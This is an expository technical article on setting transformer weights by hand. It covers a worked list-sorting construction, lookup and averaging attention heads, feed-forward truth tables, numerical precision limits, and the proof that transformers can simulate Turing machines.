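# Transformer weights set by hand and the weights that training finds

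## What it means to set a transformer's weights by hand

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models. It turns a sequence of symbols into a prediction through a fixed series of matrix multiplications and a few simple nonlinear steps. The numbers in the matrices, called weights, determine what it computes. Engineers almost always obtain them by training, in which an optimization procedure adjusts the weights, often billions of them, until the predictions fit a body of examples. But the architecture doesn't require training. For a small enough task, a person can work out on paper which weights make the network sort a list or add two integers, and a compiler or a language model can do this too. Researchers call weights set this way a construction. A construction proves only that the architecture can implement an algorithm.

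### Parts of a transformer

A transformer reads its input as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) used a vocabulary of 52 tokens, consisting of the numbers from 0 to 50 and a separator, SEP. They trained a one-layer transformer on sequences such as 8, 3, 5, SEP, 3, 5, 8. Each sequence starts with an unsorted list without repeated numbers, and after SEP the network has to produce the same numbers in increasing order.

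The network first looks up each token's embedding, a vector of $d$ numbers, in a table. It usually adds a positional encoding, a second vector that depends only on the token's position, because attention by itself takes almost no account of order. The original 2017 transformer built its positional encodings from sines and cosines. Theoretical work often uses something simpler, such as the position $i$ itself or $i/n$, where $n$ is the length of the input; *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) lists several variants. The sum of the two vectors is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector that the network keeps at each position. Every later component reads from the residual stream and adds its result to it.

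An attention head moves information between positions. It multiplies the vector $x_i$ at position $i$ by one weight matrix to get a query, and each vector $x_j$ by two others to get a key and a value. Query and key together give a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The head then adds the weighted average of the values to the residual stream:

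$$s_{ij}=\frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d_k}},\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m\le i}e^{s_{im}}},\qquad \text{output}_i=W_O\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,W_V x_j$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors. In language models the sums run only up to position $i$, so no position uses later tokens. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so a position that scores 5 higher than another gets about 150 times its weight. Many theoretical papers assume hard attention, in which the highest-scoring position gets all the weight, or tied positions share it. A layer usually has several heads and adds their outputs.

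A feed-forward layer follows the heads and works on each position separately. It computes $W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x+b_1)+b_2$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Layer normalization comes before or after each of these steps. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries from each entry and divides by their standard deviation (with a small constant added under the root), then scales and shifts each entry by learned amounts. This helps training but discards the size of the vector, which a hand-set network may use to store a number. Some theoretical papers leave out layer normalization.

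After the last layer, an output matrix turns the vector at the last position into one score per vocabulary token, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities. The network emits one token, appends it to the input and runs again. In the sorting task, it receives 8, 3, 5, SEP and should emit 3, then receives 8, 3, 5, SEP, 3 and should emit 5. Emitted tokens that hold intermediate work form a scratchpad, or chain of thought. With an unlimited scratchpad, a transformer can in principle do whatever a Turing machine can.

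### A sorter worked out on paper

After the separator, the next number to output is the smallest one in the context that is larger than the current token, and a single attention head can find it.

Each token's embedding has a 1 in its own slot among the first 52 of 104 dimensions and 0 elsewhere. The query and key matrices are set so that a query from the number $a$ and a key from the number $b$ produce a score of $-5(b-a)$ if $b$ is larger than $a$, and $-300$ otherwise. The separator counts as $-1$ as a query and always scores $-300$ as a key. If the context is 8, 3, 5, SEP, 3, the current token is the final 3, so the 5 scores $-10$, the 8 scores $-25$ and everything else scores $-300$. Softmax then puts all but about three ten-millionths of the weight on the 5. The head's value and output matrices copy the attended token into the other 52 slots, and the network's final output matrix reads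 only from those slots. Even when the numbers larger than the current one are consecutive, the smallest of them gets more than 99% of the weight.

This sorter uses neither positional encodings nor a feed-forward layer, but it requires that numbers never repeat. Given 5, 5, 3, it would drop the second 5, since 5 is not larger than 5.

### Four readings of "a transformer can sort"

Training starts from random weights. The training program feeds the network an example, and a loss function measures how far off the prediction was. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct token. Backpropagation computes the slope of the loss with respect to every weight, an optimizer moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and the cycle repeats. Urdshals and Urdshals used 150,000 sequences of ten-number lists in batches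 of 512, the Adam optimizer with a learning rate of 0.001, and mild weight decay, which pulls the weights toward zero. Their baseline network had two heads of dimension 48 and a residual stream of 96. It picked up sorting rapidly in the first hundred steps, without anyone specifying an algorithm.

So "a transformer can sort" may be a claim that sorting is representable, meaning that some set of weights makes the network give the right answer for every list in the domain. The paper sorter proves this for one layer with one head of dimension 52. Such a claim is exact and always concerns a stated architecture. The score table, as written, does not fit into the slightly narrower heads that Urdshals and Urdshals trained.

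Saying that a transformer can sort may instead mean that sorting is learnable. From random initialization, with this data and this optimizer, training reaches, with high probability, weights that make few errors. This claim is about the training procedure and its random draws, not just whether such weights exist, so the evidence for it is repeated training runs or a theorem about the procedure. Strobl and colleagues call expressivity a prerequisite for trainability. If no weights compute the function, training can't find them, but such weights can exist without training ever finding them. The setup also affects learning. Without layer normalization, the sorting network learned more slowly and reached only 20% accuracy for part of the run.

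Even when training succeeds, it may not find the weights a person had in mind. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes three 12-layer transformers, with one head per layer, trained on the same retrieval task over pairs of tokens. In all three, the first useful head linked the two tokens of each pair, but the rest of their circuits were very different. Each network used four heads, although three are enough for the task.

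A third reading is that one particular trained network produces the same outputs as a sorting algorithm. Tests of this cover only a sample of the possible lists, since there are about 12.8 billion ways to choose ten numbers from 51, before counting the orders in which they can appear. Urdshals and Urdshals show how the choice of sample can matter. They trained one network on lists whose neighbouring sorted numbers were 2.2 apart on average. It behaved like a sorter on such lists but had a considerably higher loss on ordinary lists, where the average gap is 4.7.

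Finally, the sentence can mean that the components inside that network carry out the algorithm. Multiplying a head's matrices with the embedding and output matrices gives two 52-by-52 tables. One holds the attention scores between tokens, and the other shows how attending to a token changes the output scores. In the trained sorters, the attention table broadly favours numbers slightly larger than the current one and the output table copies them, much as in the paper version, though the details differ. The baseline's two heads divided the numbers between them, each copying its own ranges. In the network trained on narrow gaps, one head copied everything while the other pushed down the scores of the tokens it attended to. The attention table was also unreliable where training data were sparse. In one region of the baseline's table, which accounts for 0.24% of the training data, attention rose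 with larger numbers when it should have fallen, and the loss was roughly ten times that of the common regions.

Reading tables like these is still observation. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues that observation yields correlations, and that researchers have to manipulate a head to learn what it causes. Urdshals and Urdshals also did this, by replacing the suppressing head's output with its average over the dataset. Accuracy did not change and the loss rose slightly, so the copying head accounts for nearly all of that network's performance. The paper sorter is what philosophers would call a how-possibly explanation. Researchers could have used it to decide what to look for, but not to predict how much each head contributes.

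### Input length and numerical precision

The phrase "for every list" doesn't specify how long the lists may be. The paper sorter uses the same weights for three numbers and for thirty, and its vocabulary caps the length at 51. Most tasks have no such cap. A uniform construction provides one setting of the weights that works for inputs of every length. A per-length construction is weaker because it provides weights only up to a given maximum length $N$, and those weights may change or grow in number as $N$ grows.

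Allowing a different network for each input length can make a claim nearly empty. Strobl and colleagues illustrate this with Boolean circuits. There is exactly one string of 1s of each length, so a separate circuit for each length can have the answer wired in, and the family of circuits then "recognizes" even sets that no computer program can decide. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of construction techniques, sets rules to prevent this. It allows positional encodings and numerical precision to depend on length. It also allows the weights to depend on a maximum length, provided that the construction states how the number of weights scales, and it calls for limits on the computation needed to produce them. Per-length constructions are also awkward to compare with trained networks, since training would have to find a different network for each maximum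 length.

Precision raises a similar problem. In theory the weights and activations are real numbers, but hardware stores them in a fixed number of bits. With a fixed number of bits, a head cannot average over an input of length $n$ once $n is large enough, because each attention weight $1/n$ rounds down to zero. With unlimited digits, a single activation can store an entire input, which no real network does reliably. Many theorists assume a precision between these two. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, count precision as a resource alongside layers and heads, and often assume a number of bits proportional to $\log n$.

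### Programmed networks before transformers

Researchers built programs into neural networks by hand long before transformers existed. In the 1940s, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed how units with a hard threshold can implement logic gates. Networks of these units can therefore simulate finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of states that read a string one symbol at a time.

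Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, got much further with units that hold continuous values. Their network is recurrent, so the same units update one another at every time step. One activation stores a whole stack of bits as a fraction in base 4, writing 0 as the digit 1 and 1 as the digit 3. A stack with 1 on top of 0 is then 0.31 in base 4, or 13/16. Popping the top bit $I$ maps $q$ to $4q-2I-1$, which gives $13/4-3=1/4$, the code for a stack holding a single 0. Pushing $I$ maps $q$ to $q/4+(2I+1)/4$. To read the top bit, a unit computes $4q-2$ and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. The unused digits leave a gap between the two cases, so the clipped value is exactly 0 or 1. Two such stacks can hold the tape of a Turing machine, one for each side of its reading head, and 1,058 units suffice for a universal machine. The construction requires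 exact arithmetic. A stack of thirty bits takes about sixty binary digits, more than the 53 of a standard double-precision number.

Recurrent networks trained to imitate finite automata tended to fail on long strings, because the activations that represented the current state drifted a little at each step. To address this, Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, set the weights directly. They used one unit per state and one more to indicate whether the string is accepted. Each weight they programmed was $H$ or $-H$, and each state unit had a bias of $-H/2$. They proved that for a large enough finite $H$ the activations stay close to two stable values, so the network classifies strings of any length correctly. In a test with a random 100-state automaton and 1,000 strings of 1,000 symbols each, the network made no errors once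 $H$ exceeded 6.3.

Others set weights by hand to give training a better starting point, and cared less about exactness. Noordewier, Towell and Shavlik (1990), in *Training Knowledge-Based Neural Networks to Recognize Genes in DNA Sequences*, translated rough biological rules into a network and let training correct them. Towell and Shavlik (1994), in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, give the full method for this system, called KBANN. To encode "A holds if B, C and D hold and E does not", they put a weight of 4 on B, C and D and $-4$ on E, and set the threshold of A to $(3-\tfrac12)\cdot 4=10$. When all conditions are met, the input is 12 and the unit's activation is 0.88. If one condition fails, the activation drops to 0.12. They describe training networks built this way as their new idea, and the wiring itself as old.

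Towell and Shavlik tested KBANN, which sets a network's initial weights from rules, on two DNA tasks. The first was to recognize promoters, short sequences that precede genes. The rules alone identified none of the 53 promoters, but they were valuable as initial weights. With about 15 training examples, KBANN came within five percentage points of the error it reached with all 80, while an ordinary network needed more than 50 to get close to its own final error. A control network with the same wiring but random weights generalized worse, so the benefit did not come from the wiring alone. The second task was to find the boundaries at which cells cut out superfluous DNA. With the largest training set, the ordinary network's error was about two percentage points lower than KBANN's. One explanation they offer is that the rules kept KBANN from reaching a very different solution.

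Some of this work carried over directly to transformers. A 2020 proof that transformers can simulate Turing machines reduces the problem to simulating a recurrent network, then uses Siegelmann and Sontag's construction. Newer work mostly builds on attention, sometimes through RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to attention heads and feed-forward layers. Yang and colleagues break such constructions down into reusable pieces, including a head that fetches the previous token and a feed-forward layer that takes the larger of two numbers.

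## How single operations are written into weights

People who set a transformer's weights by hand use the residual stream as memory. They reserve some of its dimensions for each variable, and each layer reads some dimensions and writes its result into others that still hold zero. Each variable therefore gets its value only once, and all later layers can read it. In their *Transformer Cookbook*, Yang and colleagues compare such a network to a straight-line program, one without loops.

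### Codes for letters, positions and counts

A variable with $k$ possible values, such as a letter or a position up to some maximum length, usually takes up $k$ dimensions. Each value gets a one-hot code, with a 1 in its own dimension and 0 in the rest, like the embeddings in the paper sorter. Two one-hot codes have a dot product of 1 if they agree and 0 if they differ, and attention scores are dot products, so a head can compare values directly. A numerical quantity needs only one dimension. The compiler in *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023), which turns programs into transformer weights, uses both formats, as *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) describes. It gives each variable its own subspace, orthogonal to all the others.

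Counts are awkward to store directly because they grow with the input length $n$, while activations stay bounded in a transformer with bounded positional encodings. Constructions therefore usually store a count $C$ as $C/n$, or as $C/i$ at position $i$. Two counts at the same position have the same denominator, so the transformer can still compare them.

### Heads that look up and heads that average

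Suppose that position $i$ has to fetch a value from position $q_i$. Its residual stream holds three things: the one-hot code of $q_i$, the one-hot code of $i$ itself, and its own value $v_i$. For inputs of up to $N$ tokens this takes $2N+1$ dimensions. The lookup head then has the matrices

$$W_Q=\begin{bmatrix} I & 0 & 0\end{bmatrix},\qquad W_K=\begin{bmatrix} 0 & I & 0\end{bmatrix},\qquad W_V=\begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 & 1\end{bmatrix}.$$

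The query is the code of $q_i$ and the key at position $j$ is the code of $j$. Their dot product is 1 if $j=q_i$ and 0 otherwise, so with hard attention the head returns exactly $v_{q_i}$. Replacing the identity in $W_Q$ with a different table of numbers can produce any other table of scores, which is how the paper sorter could give the next larger number the highest score. In the programming language RASP, the `select` operation does the comparison and `aggregate` averages the selected values.

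One-hot positions are expensive, since a thousand positions need a thousand dimensions per code. Yang and colleagues describe a cheaper lookup that stores positions as plain numbers. The query is $(q_i, 1)$ and the key is $(2j, -j^2)$, so the score is

$$2q_ij-j^2=q_i^2-(j-q_i)^2,$$

which is largest at $j=q_i$ and lower by 1 at the neighbouring positions. This takes five dimensions at any length. Another option is to give each position a random vector with entries $\pm1/\sqrt m$. With high probability, different vectors then have dot products close to zero. If the tolerated overlap is 1/4, their formula gives a width $m$ of about 2,800 for a million positions. For a thousand positions it gives about 1,460, so there one-hot codes are actually smaller.

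An averaging head is even simpler. Set $W_Q$ and $W_K$ to zero, and every score is zero, so softmax gives each of the $i$ visible positions the weight $1/i$. If one dimension holds a 1 wherever a token has some property $P$, and $W_V$ copies that dimension, the output is

$$\frac{1}{i}\,\#\{\,j\le i : P(j)\,\}.$$

On the string xacx, with "is an x" as the property, the head returns 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. This head is exact under softmax. Lindner and colleagues compiled a program for the same task into a network with a 14-dimensional residual stream. Twelve dimensions hold the input codes, one marks the x's and one holds the fraction. C-RASP, a restricted relative of RASP, can move information between positions only by this kind of counting.

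### Tests and tables in the feed-forward layer

Programs constantly ask yes-or-no questions, such as whether a count is positive. Two ReLU units can answer that one, up to a tolerance $\epsilon$:

$$\mathrm{positive}_\epsilon(x)=\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\epsilon)}{\epsilon}$$

This is 0 for $x\le0$ and 1 for $x\ge\epsilon$. In matrix form, $W_1$ is a column of two 1s, $b_1$ is $(0,-\epsilon)$ and $W_2$ is $(1/\epsilon,-1/\epsilon)$. An equality test takes three units:

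$$\mathrm{zero}_\epsilon(x)=\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(x+\epsilon)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\epsilon)}{\epsilon}$$

It equals 1 at $x=0$ and 0 once $x$ is at least $\epsilon$ away. Both functions are continuous, so they return values between 0 and 1 for inputs strictly inside the tolerance. With $\epsilon=1$, whole numbers never fall there, but fractions can. Two counts stored as $C/i$ may differ by as little as $1/N$, so $\epsilon$ has to be $1/N$ and the output weights become $N$.

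Yang and colleagues' checker for nested brackets works only up to a maximum length. It encodes an opening bracket as $+1$ and a closing one as $-1$. An averaging head then gives each position $i$ the running balance $B_i$ divided by $i$, which is negative exactly when more brackets have closed than opened. One ReLU unit computes the error $\mathrm{ReLU}(-B_i/i)$, and a head in the second layer averages these errors. The brackets match if the balance and the average error are both zero at the last position. These weights are the same for every input length. But for an input of length $n$ the average error may be as small as $1/n^2$, so turning it into a 0 or 1 takes a weight of about $n^2$, which has to be set for a chosen maximum length.

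For functions of several bits, the feed-forward layer can store the whole truth table, with one hidden unit per row. For exclusive-or, which is 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1, the weights are

$$W_1=\begin{bmatrix}-1&-1\\-1&1\\1&-1\\1&1\end{bmatrix},\quad b_1=\begin{bmatrix}1\\0\\0\\-1\end{bmatrix},\quad W_2=\begin{bmatrix}0&1&1&0\end{bmatrix},\quad b_2=0.$$

On the input $(1,0)$ the four hidden units compute 0, 0, 1 and 0, so only the unit for that row of the table is active, and $W_2$ returns the entry stored for it. Any other function of two bits can be computed by changing only $W_2$. The table doubles in size with each additional bit, so ten bits need 1,024 units. For one-hot inputs, each row is a combination of the variables' values, and the unit for "first variable is $a$, second is $b$" adds the two matching dimensions and subtracts 1.

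Tracr also builds its feed-forward layers for one-hot variables as lookup tables. For numerical variables it uses piecewise linear approximations, which cannot represent a curved function exactly.

### Working around layer normalization

Lindner and colleagues leave layer normalization out of their networks. A construction for the standard architecture has to account for it, usually by storing every value twice, as $x$ and $-x$. The mean of such a vector is zero, so normalization (without its learned shift) only multiplies the vector by a positive factor, which may differ from one position to the next. This changes the numbers but preserves their signs and their order within each position.

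Normalization can also turn a tiny difference into a clear signal without any large weight. If each entry of a vector is at least $\delta$ away from zero, a feed-forward layer can clip all of them to $\pm\delta$ by computing $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+\delta)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\delta)-\delta$. If the entries come in opposite pairs, their mean is zero and their standard deviation is $\delta$, so normalization returns exactly $\pm1$ when the small constant under the square root is zero. With a constant of $10^{-5}$, a common default, signals well below 0.003 remain small.

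A third trick recovers a count from a fraction. An averaging head supplies $C/i$, and if every input starts with a special beginning-of-sequence token, the same kind of head supplies $1/i$ as well. Normalizing the vector $(C/i,\,1/i,\,-C/i,\,-1/i)$ gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{C^2+1}}\;(C,\,1,\,-C,\,-1),$$

in which $i$ no longer appears. A count of 3 becomes $(1.34, 0.45, -1.34, -0.45)$ whether it comes from position 10 or position 500. Yang and colleagues call this a layer-norm hash and use it as a code for lookup. In a standard transformer, though, normalization acts on the entire residual stream, so other variables would disturb the factor. They therefore add a matrix before the normalization to mask those variables out.

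### How closely softmax imitates hard attention

Softmax never gives a position exactly zero weight, so a lookup head always mixes in a little of every other value. How much depends on the score gap. Suppose the correct position scores $s^*$, each of $n$ wrong positions scores at most $s^*-g$, and all scores are multiplied by a constant $c$. The weight on a wrong position $j$ is then

$$\alpha_j=\frac{e^{cs_j}}{\sum_m e^{cs_m}}\le\frac{e^{cs_j}}{e^{cs^*}}\le e^{-cg},$$

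because the sum in the denominator contains $e^{cs^*}$ and its other terms are positive. All $n$ wrong positions together receive at most $n\,e^{-cg}$. To keep this leakage below $\delta$, it is enough that

$$c\ge\frac{\ln(n/\delta)}{g}.$$

For $n=1000$, $g=1$ and $\delta=0.001$, this is $\ln(10^6)$, or about 13.8. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, state the bound as $2n\,e^{-g}$ for scores that already include the scaling. The extra factor of 2 arises because they count the leaked weight twice, once at the wrong positions and once as weight missing from the correct position.

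The scale $c$ grows only with the logarithm of the input length, so an input ten times as long adds 2.3 to it. The scale can be smaller still if the head fetches a 0 or a 1, because a step test can then correct any error of up to 1/4. In that case, Yang and colleagues' formula $\ln(8N)/g$ gives a scale of about 9 for a thousand positions.

The weights have to include the factor $c$. $W_Q$ also has to offset the attention formula's division of scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$, which is about 32 for a one-hot lookup over a thousand positions. The nonzero entries of $W_Q$ therefore become about 437 instead of 1.

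The more compact position codes need higher numerical precision. For the layer-norm hash, the gap between neighbouring positions near $n$ is about $2/n^4$. At position 100 that is $2\times10^{-8}$, and the bound requires a $c$ of more than 500 million. Even a $c$ that large wouldn't help in 32-bit arithmetic. The scores there are close to 4, where neighbouring 32-bit numbers are $2.4\times10^{-7}$ apart, so the correct score and the runner-up round to the same number. The quadratic lookup keeps its gap of 1, but its scores grow as the square of the position. Beyond position 4,096 they are too large for 32-bit numbers to represent every integer. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, this happens beyond position 16.

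Brösamle and Eckstein designed their constructions around this problem. They write positions in binary and let the residual stream contain only $-1$, 0 and 1, so different scores are at least $1/\sqrt{d_k}$ apart. Multiplying both $W_Q$ and $W_K$ by $c$ widens the gap by a factor of $c^2$, and $c$ needs to grow only like $(\log n)^{3/4}$, where $n$ is the context length. The network's weights take the values 0, $\pm1$, $\pm2$ and $\pm c$. After each attention step, a feed-forward layer rounds any entry within 1/4 of $-1$, 0 or 1 to that value, so errors don't build up from layer to layer. They estimate that bfloat16 activations and attention weights suffice for contexts of up to about $10^{38}$ tokens. The drawback is that depth and width grow with $\log n$.

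None of this makes a softmax lookup exact in real-number arithmetic. *Counting Like Transformers* (2024) points out that nobody knew how to simulate hard attention exactly with softmax when there are ties, and defines a more restricted variant of RASP whose programs compile exactly.

### A complete network that counts letters

In the histogram task, the model must output, at each position, the number of times that position's token occurs in the whole string. The correct output for babcb is 3, 1, 3, 1, 3. *Counting in Small Transformers* (Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová, 2024) gives several constructions for this task, one of which is small enough to write out in full for strings of five letters from the alphabet a, b, c. It has one layer, no positional encoding and no layer normalization. Each position can attend to the entire string, including later tokens.

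The embeddings are one-hot, so a is $(1,0,0)$, b is $(0,1,0)$ and c is $(0,0,1)$. The attention head averages over the string:

$$W_Q=W_K=0,\qquad W_V=W_O=I.$$

The feed-forward layer has one hidden unit per letter and one output for each possible count from 1 to 5. These outputs are the network's scores, with no residual connection around the layer.

$$W_1=I,\quad b_1=\begin{bmatrix}-1\\-1\\-1\end{bmatrix},\quad W_2=\begin{bmatrix}10&10&10\\20&20&20\\30&30&30\\40&40&40\\50&50&50\end{bmatrix},\quad b_2=\begin{bmatrix}-1\\-4\\-9\\-16\\-25\end{bmatrix}$$

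On the input babcb, the head outputs the average of the five embeddings, $(0.2, 0.6, 0.2)$, at every position. This vector contains all three letter counts divided by 5, but doesn't show which count a given position needs. The residual connection supplies that by adding the position's own embedding.

| Token | After attention | Hidden units | Scores for counts 1 to 5 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
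| b | (0.2, 1.6, 0.2) | (0, 0.6, 0) | 5, 8, **9**, 8, 5 | 3 |
| a | (1.2, 0.6, 0.2) | (0.2, 0, 0) | **1**, 0, −3, −8, −15 | 1 |
| c | (0.2, 0.6, 1.2) | (0, 0, 0.2) | **1**, 0, −3, −8, −15 | 1 |

Because an averaged count is never more than 1, the bias of $-1$ sets the units for the other letters to zero, while the unit for the position's own letter keeps its count divided by 5. The last step uses that number to choose among five outputs. If the count is $m$, the score for answer $k$ is $10k\cdot m/5-k^2=2km-k^2$, which is the same expression as in the quadratic lookup and is largest at $k=m$. Behrens and colleagues set their output weights by a different rule that also puts the boundaries halfway between consecutive counts.

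The network always ranks the right answer first, but doesn't give it a very high probability. For b, softmax gives the answer 3 a probability of only 0.56. Multiplying $W_2$ and $b_2$ by 10 raises this to 0.9999, but the weights are then as large as 500.

Behrens and colleagues also show that a single hidden unit is enough if a beginning-of-sequence token precedes the string. They give this token the embedding $(1,1,1)$ and use the dot product of two embeddings as the attention score. A b then scores 1 with the extra token, 1 with every b and 0 with the other letters. The more b's there are, the smaller the extra token's attention weight. In babcb, that weight is 0.21 for each of the three b's and 0.29 for the single a. The hidden unit adds up the three dimensions and subtracts 1, giving 1.42 for b and 1.58 for a, and the output layer determines the count from this value.

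This version stores less but needs more precise arithmetic. The hidden values for counts 4 and 5 are about 0.04 apart in strings of five letters, but those for 29 and 30 are only 0.0013 apart in strings of thirty. Under softmax, the method fails without the extra token, because attention weights sum to 1 and any feature shared by all tokens averages to the same value whatever the count.

### What the finished weights look like

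Weights made this way are easy to recognize. For an alphabet of 32 tokens and strings of length 10, about 92% of the averaging construction's 6,506 embedding entries, weights and biases are zero. The others are round numbers, often 1 or $-1$, with large multiples where the design requires a sharp choice. Each dimension of the residual stream has one meaning the designer can name, while trained networks often store features in overlapping directions.

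That layout uses more dimensions than it needs. Lindner and colleagues compressed their 14-dimensional network for computing fractions to six dimensions without hurting its performance. They trained only a matrix that maps the old residual stream to a smaller one.

Trained networks can resemble a construction without sharing its numbers. *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021), which introduced RASP and the histogram task, reports that compiled and learned attention patterns were strongly similar for the version of the task with a beginning-of-sequence token. Behrens and colleagues found that trained weights did not match their constructions one-to-one, even when both were perfectly accurate. In one trained network, attention weights depended only on position. For strings of length 10, each token put about 0.16 of its attention on itself and 0.09 on each of the others, whereas the construction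 puts 0.1 on every position.

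## Simulating Turing machines and computers

An attention head that averages, another that looks up a value, and a feed-forward layer that stores a table are enough to build a general-purpose computer. Researchers first showed this for Turing machines, the idealized computers that theorists use to define what an algorithm can do. More recently, they have built transformers that run compiled C programs.

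### A Turing machine on paper

A Turing machine has a tape of cells, each holding one symbol from a finite alphabet $\Sigma$, and a head that stands on one cell at a time. It also has a current state from a finite set $Q$. Its program is a finite table, the transition function:

$$\delta(q,a)=(q',b,m)$$

If the machine is in state $q$ and the head reads $a$, the machine replaces $a$ with $b$, switches to state $q'$ and moves the head one cell right ($m=+1$) or left ($m=-1$). The tape starts with the input, followed by endless blanks. The machine accepts the input if it reaches a designated final state. A system that can simulate every such machine is Turing complete.

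Chiang, Rawski and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers and Turing Machines*, a set of lecture slides, use a machine that accepts a string of 1s if its length is a power of two. It sweeps back and forth and removes every second 1 on each pass to the right. On the input 11 it runs like this:

| Step | State | Cell | Reads | Writes | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | q1 | 0 | 1 | blank | +1 |
| 1 | q2 | 1 | 1 | x | +1 |
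| 2 | q3 | 2 | blank | blank | −1 |
| 3 | q5 | 1 | x | x | −1 |
| 4 | q5 | 0 | blank | blank | +1 |
| 5 | q2 | 1 | x | x | +1 |
| 6 | q2 | 2 | blank | accepts | |

A Turing machine overwrites its tape, but a transformer that generates text can only append tokens. To imitate the machine, the transformer has to keep a log of the steps and, at each step, work out from the log where the head is and what the cell under it contains.

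### The construction by Pérez, Marinković and Barceló

*On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (Pérez, Marinković and Barceló, 2019) announced the first proof that a transformer can simulate a Turing machine, and *Attention is Turing Complete* (Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic, 2021) gives the full version. The network has the encoder-decoder layout of the original 2017 transformer, with one encoder layer that reads the input and three decoder layers that produce tokens. For a machine with $|Q|$ states and $|\Sigma|$ symbols, the residual stream has $2|Q|+4|\Sigma|+11$ dimensions, which is 43 for 8 states and 4 symbols. Apart from constants, the positional encoding of position $i$ consists of $i$, $1/i$ and $1/i^2$.

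Each output token stands for one step. It stores the state, the symbol under the head and the most recent move, so the token for step 5 above is (q2, x, +1). There are finitely many such triples, so the vocabulary is finite. The token can't include the head's position, because the position can grow without limit.

To produce the token for step $i+1$, the network starts from the token for step $i$. In the first decoder layer, a feed-forward network looks up the transition function, using one hidden unit for each pair of state and symbol, like the table for exclusive-or in the previous section. It adds the next state, the symbol $v^{(i)}$ that the machine writes and the move $m^{(i)}$ to the residual stream at that position. The network then only has to find the symbol in the next cell.

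The second layer computes where the head will be. If the head starts in cell 0, its position is the sum of all moves so far:

$$c^{(i+1)}=m^{(0)}+m^{(1)}+\dots+m^{(i)}$$

An averaging head returns this sum divided by the number of moves, $c^{(i+1)}/(i+1)$. In the run above, the moves up to step 4 are +1, +1, −1, −1 and +1. Their average is 0.2, which stands for cell 1 after five moves. Pérez and colleagues build the next lookup to work with these fractions, without undoing the division.

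The third layer searches for the last time the head was on that cell. The nonzero parts of the query and of the key for an earlier step $j$ are

$$\text{query}=\Big(\tfrac{c^{(i+1)}}{i+1},\ \tfrac{1}{i+1},\ \tfrac{1}{3(i+1)^2}\Big),\qquad \text{key}_j=\Big(\tfrac{1}{j+1},\ \tfrac{-c^{(j)}}{j+1},\ \tfrac{1}{(j+1)^2}\Big),$$

and their dot product is

$$\frac{c^{(i+1)}-c^{(j)}}{(i+1)(j+1)}+\frac{1}{3(i+1)^2(j+1)^2}.$$

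The attention score is minus the absolute value of this number, so the head attends to the step whose dot product is closest to zero. The first term is zero exactly when the head was on the same cell at step $j$. The second term shrinks as $j$ grows, which breaks ties in favor of the latest visit, and it is small enough that any visit to the same cell scores higher than a visit to a different one.

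To find what the machine's head reads at step 5, the network compares steps 0 to 4. Their dot products are 0.213, 0.0033, −0.065, 0.0008 and 0.041. The machine's head was on cell 1 at steps 1 and 3, and the dot product for step 3 is closer to zero. The network therefore copies the x that the machine wrote at step 3.

If the head has never been on the cell, the closest value belongs to step $i$ itself. The machine moves at every step, so step $i$ can't have been on the new cell, and a final feed-forward network can treat this result as a first visit and output a blank. To handle cells that hold input symbols, Pérez and colleagues assume that the machine begins with one pass over its input, during which the decoder copies each symbol from the encoder. After this pass, the log contains an entry for every input cell.

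Chiang and colleagues present a simpler version that uses only a decoder, as today's language models do. It replaces the scoring rule above with an ordinary dot product, which combines the quadratic lookup from the previous section with a bonus of $j/(2(i+1))$ that favors later entries. A wrong cell scores at least 1 lower, and the bonus never exceeds 1/2, so it only affects the choice between visits to the same cell. If the cell has not been visited, the network fetches the input symbol from the prompt.

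### The price of the assumptions

The proof relies on hard attention, exact fractions and a scratchpad with one token per machine step. Pérez and colleagues acknowledge relying on the first two. They call hard attention fundamental to their current proof and leave softmax as an open problem.

They also show that precision must grow somewhat in their setting. Without positional encodings, a transformer of their kind gives the same answer for any two strings with the same proportions of letters. It gives the same answer for aabb and aaabbb, for example, so it can't decide whether the number of a's is even. With a fixed number of bits, a positional encoding can take only finitely many values, so it only enlarges the alphabet and the same limit applies.

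A transformer with finite precision can simulate a Turing machine that halts within $T$ steps. The bits of precision it needs are proportional to $\log T$, and it outputs at most $T$ tokens. An algorithm that runs in polynomial time therefore needs only a polynomial number of tokens. An ordinary computer can compute each of those tokens in polynomial time, so a transformer with these limits on precision and tokens can't do more than polynomial-time algorithms.

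Even so, logarithmic precision is demanding in practice. Suppose the head visited the same cell twice, two steps apart, just before step 1,000. The two dot products then differ by about $10^{-15}$. By the softmax bound in the previous section, the scores would need a multiplier of about $10^{16}$ to separate them.

Later constructions do better on some of these points and worse on others. Brösamle and Eckstein compare several of these constructions. The table gives size, precision and tokens as growth rates, without constant factors, for a machine that runs for $t$ steps.

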